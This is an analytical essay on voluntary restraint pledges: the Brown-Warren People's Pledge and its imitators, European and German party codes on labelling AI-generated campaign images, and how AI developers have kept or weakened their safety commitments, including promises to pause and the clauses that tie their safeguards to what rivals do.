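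Some of the money went to mail, phone calls and voter turnout instead. By October 2012, according to Dooling, the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, was spending $200,000 on mail attacking Brown and $500,000 on getting voters to the polls. Americans for Tax Reform had spent more than $400,000 on mail against Warren, and a super PAC called America 360 had spent about $200,000 on mail for Brown. Crossroads GPS, the sister group of American Crossroads, had spent nearly $216,000 on recorded phone calls supporting Brown's side. The Boston Globe complained that the calls violated the spirit of the pledge, but Warren's campaign didn't ask Brown to pay for them.

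These sums come to about $1.5 million. We don't know how much of it the groups would have spent on mail and phone calls anyway, since Common Cause didn't compare that spending across the four states. Sitaraman thinks some diversion is useful, because candidates can choose which channels to leave open. A television attack reaches everyone and may define a candidate, while a canvasser mostly persuades people to vote. But a leaflet can be just as deceptive as a television ad and is much harder for the other side to spot.

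A 1996 pact in the same state offers a rough comparison. Senator John Kerry and his challenger, Governor William Weld, agreed to spend no more than $6.9 million each, with outside spending counted against the limit. They set no penalty, and the pact broke down weeks before the election as each accused the other of cheating. The missing penalty may explain the failure, but Kerry and Weld had also promised to limit their own spending, which is a bigger sacrifice than giving up ads by outside groups.

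### When both sides will sign

The pledge appealed to both Brown and Warren because each feared outside spending on the other's behalf. Groups had spent almost twice as much against Brown as against Warren, which gave him a reason to sign. Warren had reason to sign too, because pro-Republican groups were spending about three times as much on Senate races nationally as pro-Democratic ones, and she was a well-known critic of Wall Street. Both campaigns could also afford plenty of their own advertising. Bierman adds that their consultants earned money from placing the campaigns' ads, so the consultants benefited financially from keeping outside groups away.

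Sitaraman sets out how the expected balance of money should affect the chances of a deal:

| Candidates' own funds | Outside money | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | Depends on other political factors |
| Equal | Favours one side | The other side offers; a deal is likely only if each believes it is the one at a disadvantage |
| Unequal | Equal | Uncertain |
| Unequal | Favours the richer candidate | Uncertain |
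| Unequal | Favours the poorer candidate | The richer candidate offers and the poorer one refuses |

He thinks Brown and Warren may have been in the second position, with each side expecting the worst. This is a slightly odd basis for cooperation, because a more accurate forecast of outside spending could have prevented the deal. A clear favourite also gains by offering a pledge that blocks late outside spending that might rescue the opponent, and the likely loser should refuse it. Refusing does more damage to a candidate when journalists will press the point, or when the candidate has a reputation for clean government to protect.

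On this account, a pledge suits a close race between two well-funded candidates who care about their press coverage, and few races fit that description.

### The copies

Ed Markey and Stephen Lynch, two Democratic congressmen who competed in a 2013 primary for Kerry's old seat in Massachusetts, were the first Senate candidates to copy the pledge. They extended it to direct mail from outside groups, except mail that organisations sent to their own members.

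Tom Steyer, a Californian billionaire who opposed the Keystone XL oil pipeline, tested the agreement almost at once. He demanded that Lynch stop supporting the pipeline or face attacks, and then paid for Facebook ads. WBUR's *Markey To Billionaire Steyer* (2013) reports that Markey's campaign manager called the ads a "clear violation", while Steyer's spokesman said they didn't mention either candidate. Sunlight Foundation's *People's splurge* (2013) records that Markey's campaign said it would pay half the cost of the online ads. Steyer's group kept advertising anyway, and by the end of the primary it had spent about $350,000 on ads attacking Lynch. The penalty gives a donor little reason to stop if he cares more about a pipeline than about a candidate's campaign funds.

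Most of the other outside spending stayed within the pledge's terms and still helped Markey. The Center for Public Integrity (2013) counted about $2 million in all, nearly 90 per cent of it for Markey or against Lynch, who lost by 15 points. The League of Conservation Voters alone spent more than $830,000. WBUR's *Environmentalists Vow To Elect Markey* (2013) reports that the pledge had pushed environmental groups into organising and turnout work, which Markey's allies could easily afford. Lynch's spokesman called one pro-Markey group's spending "a bit disingenuous", although it had probably broken no rule.

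Markey then asked his Republican opponent, Gabriel Gomez, to sign. Gomez refused, saying that Markey could make the promise only because he had built up campaign money over decades in Congress. Sitaraman would expect this from a poorer candidate who hopes for outside help, but Gomez seems to have misjudged where the help would go. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mass. Senate race* puts outside spending at more than $4.5 million for Markey or against Gomez, compared with about $1.4 million for Gomez or against Markey. Some of this was spent during the primaries. A super PAC funded by a single Californian winemaker provided more than $1.1 million of support for Gomez, but only in the last weeks, and he lost.

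Races with more than two candidates raise a further difficulty, because an attack on one candidate may help all the others. Five Democrats running for Markey's old House seat signed a pledge in 2013 under which a candidate endorsed by a group would pay a penalty if that group attacked a rival. If the group had endorsed nobody, the candidates it hadn't attacked only had to post a notice on their websites for 24 hours. Sitaraman considers this second penalty negligible, and it gave groups a reason not to announce their endorsements.

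Three Democrats running for governor of Rhode Island in 2014, Gina Raimondo, Angel Taveras and Clay Pell, had more success with a pledge based on the 2012 model and brokered by Common Cause's local branch. Crowther (2014), in *Rolling Back the Tide*, found one known violation, a $1,200 newspaper ad in which a police union attacked Taveras, and both of his rivals agreed to donate to charity. The race cost $12 million. Outside groups again spent some money in ways the pledge didn't cover. A super PAC spent $75,000 on direct mail for Raimondo, and a public employees' union spent $100,000 on a video that it posted online without paying to distribute it. Crowther wrote for Public Citizen, which was promoting the pledge, and published on the day of the primary.

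### Who refuses

In 2014, Public Citizen and Common Cause wrote to candidates in more than 100 races to recommend the pledge. Public Citizen's *Pledge to Deter Outside Spending in Elections Made Strides in 2014* (2014) counts 18 races in which candidates proposed one, up from two in 2012, but doesn't give the number in which their rivals agreed. Candidates for Massachusetts attorney general also reached a deal that year, but Common Cause reported only proposals in the Senate races in Alaska, Kentucky, Georgia and New Hampshire. Wachob found that, as of August 2015, Brown and Warren were still the only opponents in a congressional general election who had both signed such a pledge.

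Public Citizen says the pledge almost always works when candidates agree to it jointly. That is partly because candidates who would be hurt by it don't agree. Many proposals may not have been serious. According to WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* (2014), candidates seemed, as often as not, to want a way to attack their opponents. Wachob quotes a campaign manager who dismissed one offer as "more than a year and over $2 million too late". Wachob's organisation opposes limits on political spending, but he explains the refusals much as Sitaraman does, saying that favourites and richer candidates gain more from a pledge, so their opponents turn it down.

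The most informative refusals came from politicians who had signed before. Brown ran for the Senate again in 2014 as a challenger in New Hampshire, and Public Citizen's *Secret, Outside Money Will Dominate NH Senate Contest* (2014) criticised him for rejecting the pledge he had championed two years earlier. Markey refused in 2019, after Congressman Joe Kennedy and the lawyer Shannon Liss-Riordan, his challengers in the Democratic primary, signed a pledge much like the one he had signed in 2013. Their pledge could take effect only if he signed too.

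Markey offered a weaker version instead in his campaign's *Senator Markey Proposes 2020 People's Pledge* (2019). Outside groups could run positive ads if they named their donors. If they ran negative ads, the candidates would hold a joint press conference to condemn them, but only after all three campaigns had agreed that the ads were negative. There was no financial penalty. BKay (2019), in *We Must Stop Both Environmental and Political Pollution*, objected that a group can present almost any message as positive and that the three campaigns would never agree on a violation. BKay was a volunteer for Kennedy, but both objections are sound. The pledge would barely constrain anyone, because a campaign that benefited from a negative ad could block the condemnation by refusing to call the ad negative.

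Markey said he wanted progressive groups to have a voice. CommonWealth Beacon's *People's Pledge becomes flashpoint in Senate primary race* pointed to the candidates' interests: Markey could expect help from big spenders who tend to favour incumbents, while Liss-Riordan was paying for much of her own campaign. The three never reached an agreement. Kennedy gave up nothing by signing the pledge, because it bound nobody until Markey signed. Outside groups spent about $8.5 million on the race, according to ProPublica's *Massachusetts's Senate Race*. The biggest spender was New Leadership PAC, which supported Kennedy and received $2 million from an old campaign committee of his father's. Markey won the primary.

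## Party agreements on online and AI-made campaign material in Europe

Several groups of European parties have promised each other to label campaign images made with AI. A missing label is easy to define as a breach, but someone has to notice that the image is artificial. Such images cost almost nothing, take seconds to produce and can spread through accounts that no party admits to running, whereas Brown and Warren could enforce their pledge because every television ad had a buyer and a price.

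### The code for the 2024 European elections

On 9 April 2024, two months before the European Parliament elections, ten "European political parties" (federations of national parties with similar politics) signed a code of conduct. International IDEA's *Driving ethical campaign standards for 2024 European elections* describes how the organisation brokered the code after meeting the federations and Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, that February.

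Reports conflicted over whether Identity and Democracy (ID), a far-right federation, had signed the code. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) reported that ID had announced it would not adhere to the code. An ID official told the German agency dpa that it had signed, though it had not fully taken part in the ceremony. International IDEA lists ID as a signatory.

International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024) contains 14 commitments. The third bans content that deceptively alters or fakes candidates, officials or anyone else involved in the election, and adds that AI-generated content "is only permitted when clearly labelled". It also encourages watermarks, which are hidden signals that software can detect.

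The code set no penalty and appointed no monitor, so monitoring was left to anyone with the time and money to do it. Signatories promised to remove offending content without delay, to cooperate with independent observers such as journalists and researchers, and to review the code after the election.

### What researchers found

Two days after the vote, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024), which identified dozens of AI-generated images in ID's campaign material, only one of them labelled. Many showed migrants "invading" Europe. Two of ID's member parties, Rassemblement National in France and Lega in Italy, also used such images. Lega's leader, Matteo Salvini, posted one of a pregnant man on X, where it drew 612,000 views.

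DFRLab's claim that nearly all of ID's posts violated the code is too strong, because ID had been using AI images since at least October 2023, before it signed the code. Three posters on its French website urged members of the European Parliament not to support a migration pact. Parliament voted on the pact the day after the signing, so the posters may well have been older than the code. But ID had also promised to remove offending material, and that covered old posters still online.

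*Artificial Elections* (Romano, Schueler and colleagues, 2024) studied France more systematically. Researchers at AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, examined the official websites and social media accounts of 38 French parties and coalitions from 1 May to 28 June 2024. Three investigators searched for suspicious images by eye and discussed the borderline cases. They then ran the images through two detection tools and a reverse image search, and counted a post only if every check pointed to AI.

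They found 51 posts, using 25 different images:

| Party | Posts with AI images | Posts with a label |
|---|---|---|
| **Reconquête** | 33 | 0 |
| **Les Patriotes** | 9 | 0 |
| **Rassemblement National** | 7 | 0 |
| **L'Alliance Rurale** | 1 | 0 |
| **Union des Démocrates et Indépendants** | 1 | 0 |

The platforms hadn't labelled any of the images either, although several large technology companies had signed their own accord on deceptive election content that February.

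The real number was probably higher, because Romano and colleagues left out images they suspected but couldn't prove were artificial, and they didn't search candidates' personal accounts. Romano told Euronews (2024) that the study was "just the tip of the iceberg". However, some of the 51 posts came from the campaign for the French parliamentary election that followed on 30 June, which the European code didn't cover.

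The European Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025) combined these findings with those of a third group, Alliance4Europe. It counted at least 131 unlabelled items, mostly from five national parties in France, Belgium and Italy, and said that such images went against the code. Because the report came out in June 2025, a year after the vote, the prospect of its criticism gave parties little reason to comply during the campaign.

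According to the same review, highly manipulative deepfakes, meaning realistic fake recordings or images of real people, were rare in the campaign. In the weeks before the vote, AI-generated content made up about 4 per cent of the disinformation that European fact-checkers examined. This is weak evidence that the code worked, because most national parties had never signed it and they seem to have avoided deepfakes too. A party caught faking a rival's voice risks a scandal with or without a pledge. The code also called for labels, which parties weren't already using. The best evidence of its effect on labelling is the conduct of ID, which posted unlabelled images before it signed and kept using them afterwards.

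### Who had actually signed

None of the five French parties that Romano and colleagues caught had signed the code, and neither had Lega. National parties could add their names, but International IDEA lists only seven that did, from Finland, Sweden, Denmark, Germany and Ireland.

European parties have little control over the campaigns that voters see. National parties choose the candidates, pay for most of the advertising and run the accounts that people follow. The code committed European parties to promote the rules internally and "encourage" their members to observe them. ID had arguably done what it promised even if Lega ignored the encouragement. ID's own unlabelled posts clearly broke the code, but they probably reached far fewer people than Salvini's.

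Ghana's party leaders at least led the organisations their violent supporters belonged to, whereas nobody in ID has authority over Salvini. A European party could threaten to expel a member party, but it would lose most of its importance if it expelled its largest members.

The Commission's survey of parties, which almost 60 national parties answered, suggests that few of them adopted the code. Only a few respondents, national or European, said they had avoided AI-generated content, labelled it or adopted their own rules on it, and most national parties gave no details. One party in Croatia and one in Luxembourg explicitly confirmed that they had followed the code. A Swedish party had decided not to, and a Czech party said it had its own code, based on "decency and national pride".

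Accounts that belong to no party also posted AI-made campaign material, and they had made no pledge. DFRLab found that a single anonymous user on X had written nine of the ten most shared posts in a campaign against Valérie Hayer, who led the French governing party's list, and that the most popular posts used AI images. On TikTok, a fan account posted an AI-generated song praising Rassemblement National's lead candidate, and more than 120 other videos reused it. A party that wanted to evade the code could quietly pass images to such accounts, and researchers would struggle to prove it.

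### Germany's agreement without the AfD

For Germany's federal election of February 2025, the national parties themselves signed a fairness agreement. According to The Swiss Times' *Parties agree on fairness agreement for Bundestag elections* (2024), the signatories were the Social Democrats (SPD), the Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU), the Greens, the liberal FDP and the Left. They promised not to disparage each other personally, to oppose extremist statements and not to spread deliberate falsehoods. TU Dresden's *Prof. Hagen im Interview* (2025) notes that the agreement also had rules on AI use.

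The left-wing populist party BSW refused to sign the agreement. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) took no part, and SPD's *Fairnessabkommen* (2024) names it as an opponent. The AfD, which had already used AI-generated images in its campaigns, then came second with about a fifth of the vote, making it the strongest party outside the agreement.

Whether such a pledge can last depends on what the signatories give up. Suppose parties A and B have signed and party C hasn't. A campaign of fake images against one rival moves 1 per cent of the vote from that rival to the attacker. If all three attack each other, each gains 2 and loses 2. If A and B stop attacking each other but still attack C, each gains 1 and loses 1, so they are no worse off and run half as many campaigns. But if A and B give up fake images altogether, each has a reason to leave the pledge, because each loses 1 to C and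 gains nothing, while C gains 2.

German parties have mostly promised the less demanding form of restraint. In a code for the 2024 European election, published by SPD (2024), the signatories promised to treat *each other* fairly and condemned the AfD. A strong AfD doesn't make that promise harder to keep, and may make it easier to sign, because the parties want to show that they stand together. In December 2024 they signed again for the federal election. For the September 2025 local elections in North Rhine-Westphalia, every major party except the AfD agreed to a code, according to The Local's *What are fairness agreements in German political campaigns* (2025). The practice has lasted, but that isn't evidence that the parties campaigned any differently.

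Parties give up more under a rule that AI images must carry a label, because it applies whoever the target is. How much they give up depends on whether unlabelled images win votes, and the French results give no sign of a large effect. Reconquête posted by far the most and won about 5 per cent in the European election, while Rassemblement National, with seven posts, won more than 31 per cent. The two parties also differ in many other ways.

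A pledge can also help a party that refuses to sign, by leaving it as the only one campaigning on a subject. The Local reports that people raised this worry in North Rhine-Westphalia. In Cologne, seven parties promised not to blame migrants for social problems, and an AfD spokesman replied that his party would not accept self-censorship. Voters who were angry about a refugee shelter could then conclude that only the AfD would speak for them. But International IDEA sees an advantage for the signatories, since a code draws attention to the parties that refuse it and gives journalists a standard for judging them. That scrutiny probably works on a party that wants to look respectable, but the AfD's spokesman seemed happy to advertise his party's refusal.

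### When every side can claim to have complied

The Cologne pact also produced one of the few recorded rulings under a German fairness agreement. Two church ombudspeople, one Protestant and one Catholic, reviewed a CDU leaflet about a refugee shelter. *Cologne Fairness Pact Draws Fire as AfD Rejects Rules*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, reports that they found the leaflet misleading but not demeaning and asked for clearer wording. The CDU declined to retract anything. Both the party and its critics could cite the ruling in their favour, because it faulted the leaflet but cleared it of the more serious charge.

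Parties could have similar arguments about the federal agreement. They can disagree about what counts as "personal disparagement", and showing that a falsehood was *deliberate* requires proof of what the speaker knew. Nobody appears to have published a ruling on whether any party broke the agreement in 2025, which could mean that the campaign was fair or that no one was responsible for deciding.

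Rules on AI can be more precise. *Richtlinien für die Kommunikation politischer Parteien in den sozialen Medien* (2024), a note by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages), describes an agreement in which parties promised to label AI-generated content and not to use deepfakes to make rivals appear to say things they never said. It would be fairly easy to judge whether a party had broken the second promise.

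Even the European code's labelling rule is ambiguous. The labelling requirement appears in a clause on deceptive fakes of candidates, officials and others involved in the election. A party could argue that a picture of an invented crowd of migrants depicts none of these people and therefore needs no label. DFRLab and the Commission read the rule more broadly, which seems closer to its plain words. But in its own review, the Commission said that images without watermarks broke the commitment, when the code required labels and only encouraged watermarks. This error by the institution that hosted the signing gives a party accused of breaking the rule an easy defence.

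### The Dutch code and the 2024 checklist

Dutch parties had signed a more specific code before their 2021 parliamentary election. According to International IDEA's *Codes of Conduct on the Rise* (2024), the lower house unanimously asked for action, the interior ministry invited the parties, and International IDEA spoke to each separately before drafting a compromise. Eleven of the 13 parties in parliament signed the 25 commitments, as did Facebook, Google, Snapchat and TikTok.

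Part of the code could be checked because the platforms had signed it too. Parties promised to refuse foreign payments for ads and to be honest about who was paying, while the platforms promised to disclose in public archives who bought ads and how much they paid. Like the broadcasters' records in Massachusetts, the archives let a rival look up a suspicious ad without the advertiser's help. They were much less useful for checking the parties' promise to keep the targeting of voters within "ethical limits", which the code did not define.

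The same approach failed in France and Germany when one side wrote the text alone. In France in 2021, the governing party proposed a set of pledges, but no other party joined. In Germany that year, 22 civil society organisations drafted a detailed code. The parties declined to sign it, and six of them issued a one-paragraph declaration instead.

From these cases International IDEA drew up a 15-step checklist, which it published in the month the European parties signed. Five of the steps separate the three agreements most clearly:

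| Step in the checklist | Netherlands 2021 | European parties 2024 | Germany 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral facilitator** | Yes | Yes | None known |
| **Broad endorsement** | 11 of 13 parties, plus four platforms | All ten European parties, but only seven national ones | Six parties, without the AfD or BSW |
| **Specific, measurable commitments** | Yes on ad spending, no on targeting | Labels required, but scope open to dispute | AI rules, alongside vague ones on tone |
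| **Independent monitoring and reporting** | Partly, through the platforms' ad archives | Encouraged, but no monitor appointed | None known |
| **Post-election review** | Promised | Promised, and some parties held one | None known |

International IDEA brokered the European code, so it knew that the code lacked independent monitoring. Two months may have been too short to negotiate monitoring, or ten federations from the far left to the far right might not have agreed on a monitor. The checklist also omits penalties, although it advises parties to agree on how they will report breaches.

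Spending was also easier to check than honesty under an agreement for Vienna's 2025 city election. In the *Fairnessabkommen für den Wien-Wahlkampf 2025* (NEOS, 2025), the parties promised to stick to facts and not to deceive anyone, particularly on social media. According to the text, the city's audit office publishes each party's campaign spending report, together with an auditor's findings on it. An auditor can compare a spending report with the invoices, but has no such records for deciding whether a post was deceptive.

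### The elections of 2026

The agreements offered to German parties in 2026 returned to older subjects and were not about AI. *Fairness-Abkommen für den Landtagswahlkampf* (2025), from the refugee council Flüchtlingsrat Baden-Württemberg, asked parties in the March 2026 state election not to campaign at migrants' expense. The council said it would publish the names of those that signed. *Fairness-Vereinbarung*, from Integrationsbeirat der Stadt Regensburg, made nearly the same request for a city election.

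Meanwhile, the use of AI images spread. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) repeated the French study for the municipal elections and found that parties still left most AI-generated content unlabelled, even when it contained a watermark. Reconquête and Renaissance, President Macron's party, used AI the most. The 2024 study had found no AI images on Renaissance's official accounts. In the Netherlands, the University of Amsterdam's *New campaign tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) followed parties and candidates in 30 municipalities and found no label on 90% of AI election content.

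Renaissance may have concluded from 2024 that parties aren't punished for leaving off a label. It may equally have adopted AI tools because they had become better and cheaper, as all kinds of businesses were doing. No agreement on AI appears to have covered either set of elections, so these figures show how parties behave without one.

The EU's AI Act makes clear labels mandatory on deepfakes from 2 August 2026, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. EU rules define a deepfake as something that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. The ten European parties had promised to label all AI-generated content, so their pledge was broader than this requirement. A cartoon of migrants storming a border, for example, would probably not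 count as a deepfake, and AI Forensics found French parties using cartoonish images as well as realistic ones.

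## How AI developers have kept their safety commitments since 2023

Most assessments of AI companies' promises depend on what the companies publish about themselves, because nobody outside a company can see how well it guards its models against theft or how carefully it tests them before release. Political parties' labeling of AI-made images is easier to check, since a researcher who finds one online can see whether it has a label.

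### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

The most detailed audit covers the eight commitments that companies first made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 smaller promises, such as letting outside experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, or paying people who report flaws. They then looked for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had kept each promise. Fifteen of the companies signed in 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

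The researchers accepted only documents that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each promise its documents showed it had kept, and no point otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and promise. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. For instance, it is hard to say what a company must do to have "empowered" its safety team.

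Wang and colleagues put the 16 companies' average score at 52 per cent. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple got four points. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

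These scores can be too low, because a company may keep a promise without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything, and describing security in detail may make theft easier. Some of the eleven companies that scored zero on security develop few models of their own, so the promise hardly applied to them.

The scores can also be too high. Half of the companies made no models that generate sound or images, yet they got full marks for their promises to mark such content as AI-made. Those marks accounted for 13 percentage points of the overall score. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Because the evidence came from the companies, a firm that published good rules and ignored them could outscore one with excellent safeguards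 that it didn't disclose. The 52 per cent is the share of promises for which companies offered some public evidence, and the share they kept could be higher or lower.

The audit also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Every company got the point for describing what its models can do, but companies would want to tell customers that anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 per cent, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the early signatories already did. Downs and colleagues made the same argument about states that sign treaties they already comply with.

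The White House did not set up a way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly after six months on what they have done about each promise and what they changed because of it.

### The Seoul deadline

One promise in the Seoul commitments of May 2024 is much easier to check. Each company agreed to publish its safety framework before the next summit, in France, as the law firm Freshfields explained at the time. That summit began on 10 February 2025.

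The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks the companies' safety policies, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days later. Ten had publicly failed to fulfil at least one part of the commitment. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The watchdog also found that even the published frameworks had vague thresholds.

Four more companies signed later. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories had still not published a framework by November 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the eight in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection, 01.AI, Minimax and the Technology Innovation Institute had published no such framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

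Twelve of the twenty developers have published frameworks, which is a mixed record, and publishing a framework is easier than following it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve against 65 risk management criteria, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave them low scores and found many commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. Political parties' codes have the same problem when they promise "goodwill".

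Outside reviewers could check compliance where a commitment's wording is clear enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for this because it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had already promised to commission such reviews.

### The grades of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent broad assessment. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and test results for nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and surveyed each company. Five replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas. Each expert decided how to weigh the 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

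The table sets these grades beside the earlier results. It leaves out Alibaba (D-) and DeepSeek (F), which were not among the Seoul signatories.

| | Points for the 2023 promises (Wang and colleagues) | Framework promised at Seoul (METR) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 80% | Published | C+ | B- |
| **OpenAI** | 83% | Published | C | C+ |
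| **Google** | 77% | Published | C | C |
| **Meta** | 67% | Published | D+ | C- |
| **Nvidia** | 50% | Published | Not graded | Not graded |
| **xAI** | Did not sign | Published | F | D |
| **Zhipu (Z.ai)** | Did not sign | None | D- | D- |
| **Mistral** | Did not sign | None | F | F |

A low grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke a promise. The experts applied their own standards of adequate safety, so a company that promised little and kept its word could still fail. Zhipu scored higher overall than xAI even though it hadn't published a framework, partly because the experts gave it some credit for the Chinese regulations it works under.

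The institute isn't neutral. It has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the experts share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Two of the 37 indicators reward cooperation and agreement more than safety: whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence.

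Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly, since their customers can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else. That is a serious objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't published the framework it had promised at Seoul.

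The index's most important finding about restraint pledges is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. The experts called this a "moving goalpost". Readers can check much of this in the companies' own documents.

### What happened to the promises to pause

Anthropic based its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, on "if-then" rules. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind.

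Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. It now lists safeguards it plans to adopt whatever other companies do and, separately, stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, says of the stricter safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Most of what remains of the pause promise depends on competitors. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

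- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their safeguards, and delay if it has to.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

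In other situations it promises no delay. In April 2026 it added that it may pause anyway.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It could no longer tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove the risk was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. And some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone, because stopping theft by the most capable states would probably require help from national security agencies.

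In the policy itself, Anthropic cites competition as its main reason for dropping the promise. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before it ever had to pause while a careless rival overtook it.

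OpenAI had introduced a rival clause, a term that lets a company relax its safeguards if a competitor doesn't match them, ten months earlier. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025, a model with "High" dangerous capabilities needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capabilities also needs them during development. But if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI argues that the other developer's model would already have raised the risk, so OpenAI's safeguards could do less to reduce it.

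Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since society would be protected only if all of them did. The latest version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is stricter in some ways, with an extra set of lower thresholds and tighter security. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes these changes but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. The Future of Life Institute recommends that the company reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments", and says it is unclear who inside the company could stop a release if executives wanted to go ahead.

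Meta made the plainest promise of the four. It wrote in its July 2025 framework that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and nobody could reduce the risk. That threshold depended on whether AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta could arguably have used the word "uniquely" as a rival clause, because a model that gives a terrorist the same help as a competitor's public model doesn't uniquely enable a catastrophe.

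Meta replaced this framework in April 2026. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) calls the new one "more rigorous" and says that protections must keep pace with more capable AI. Some of the changes support that description. Meta added the risk of losing control of an AI system, and the critical level now also covers models whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which is a lower bar than uniquely enabling one. The Future of Life Institute moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth, but still listed it among the companies that had weakened their promises to pause.

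### Retreat, or reciprocity

Critics see these changes as a retreat under commercial pressure. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted such a retreat in July 2024, writing that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns. Gallagher quotes them in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and, using evidence from The Midas Project, argues that events have proved them right.

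The change also hurt people who had relied on the promise. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", like Odysseus passing the Sirens, and telling him to hold Anthropic to it.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the new policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but thinks that openly breaking a commitment now shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defends the change on more practical grounds. He says the original policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the opposite finding could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But a strict promise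 can make the evidence needed to enforce it less reliable, especially when the company does its own testing.

Game theory also provides a case for the clauses. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players sustain restraint by making it conditional. A company gives its rivals a reason to hold back if it offers restraint only in return for theirs and they believe the offer. If it promised to hold back whatever they did, they would benefit from its restraint without having to return it.

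Under a clause worded like OpenAI's, the most careless competitor can determine how far everyone else may lower their safeguards, even if it never signed anything. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and two companies with this clause both start at 8. Neither may be the first to go lower. If an outsider then releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3, and OpenAI's other conditions are met, the clause allows both companies to drop to just above 3.

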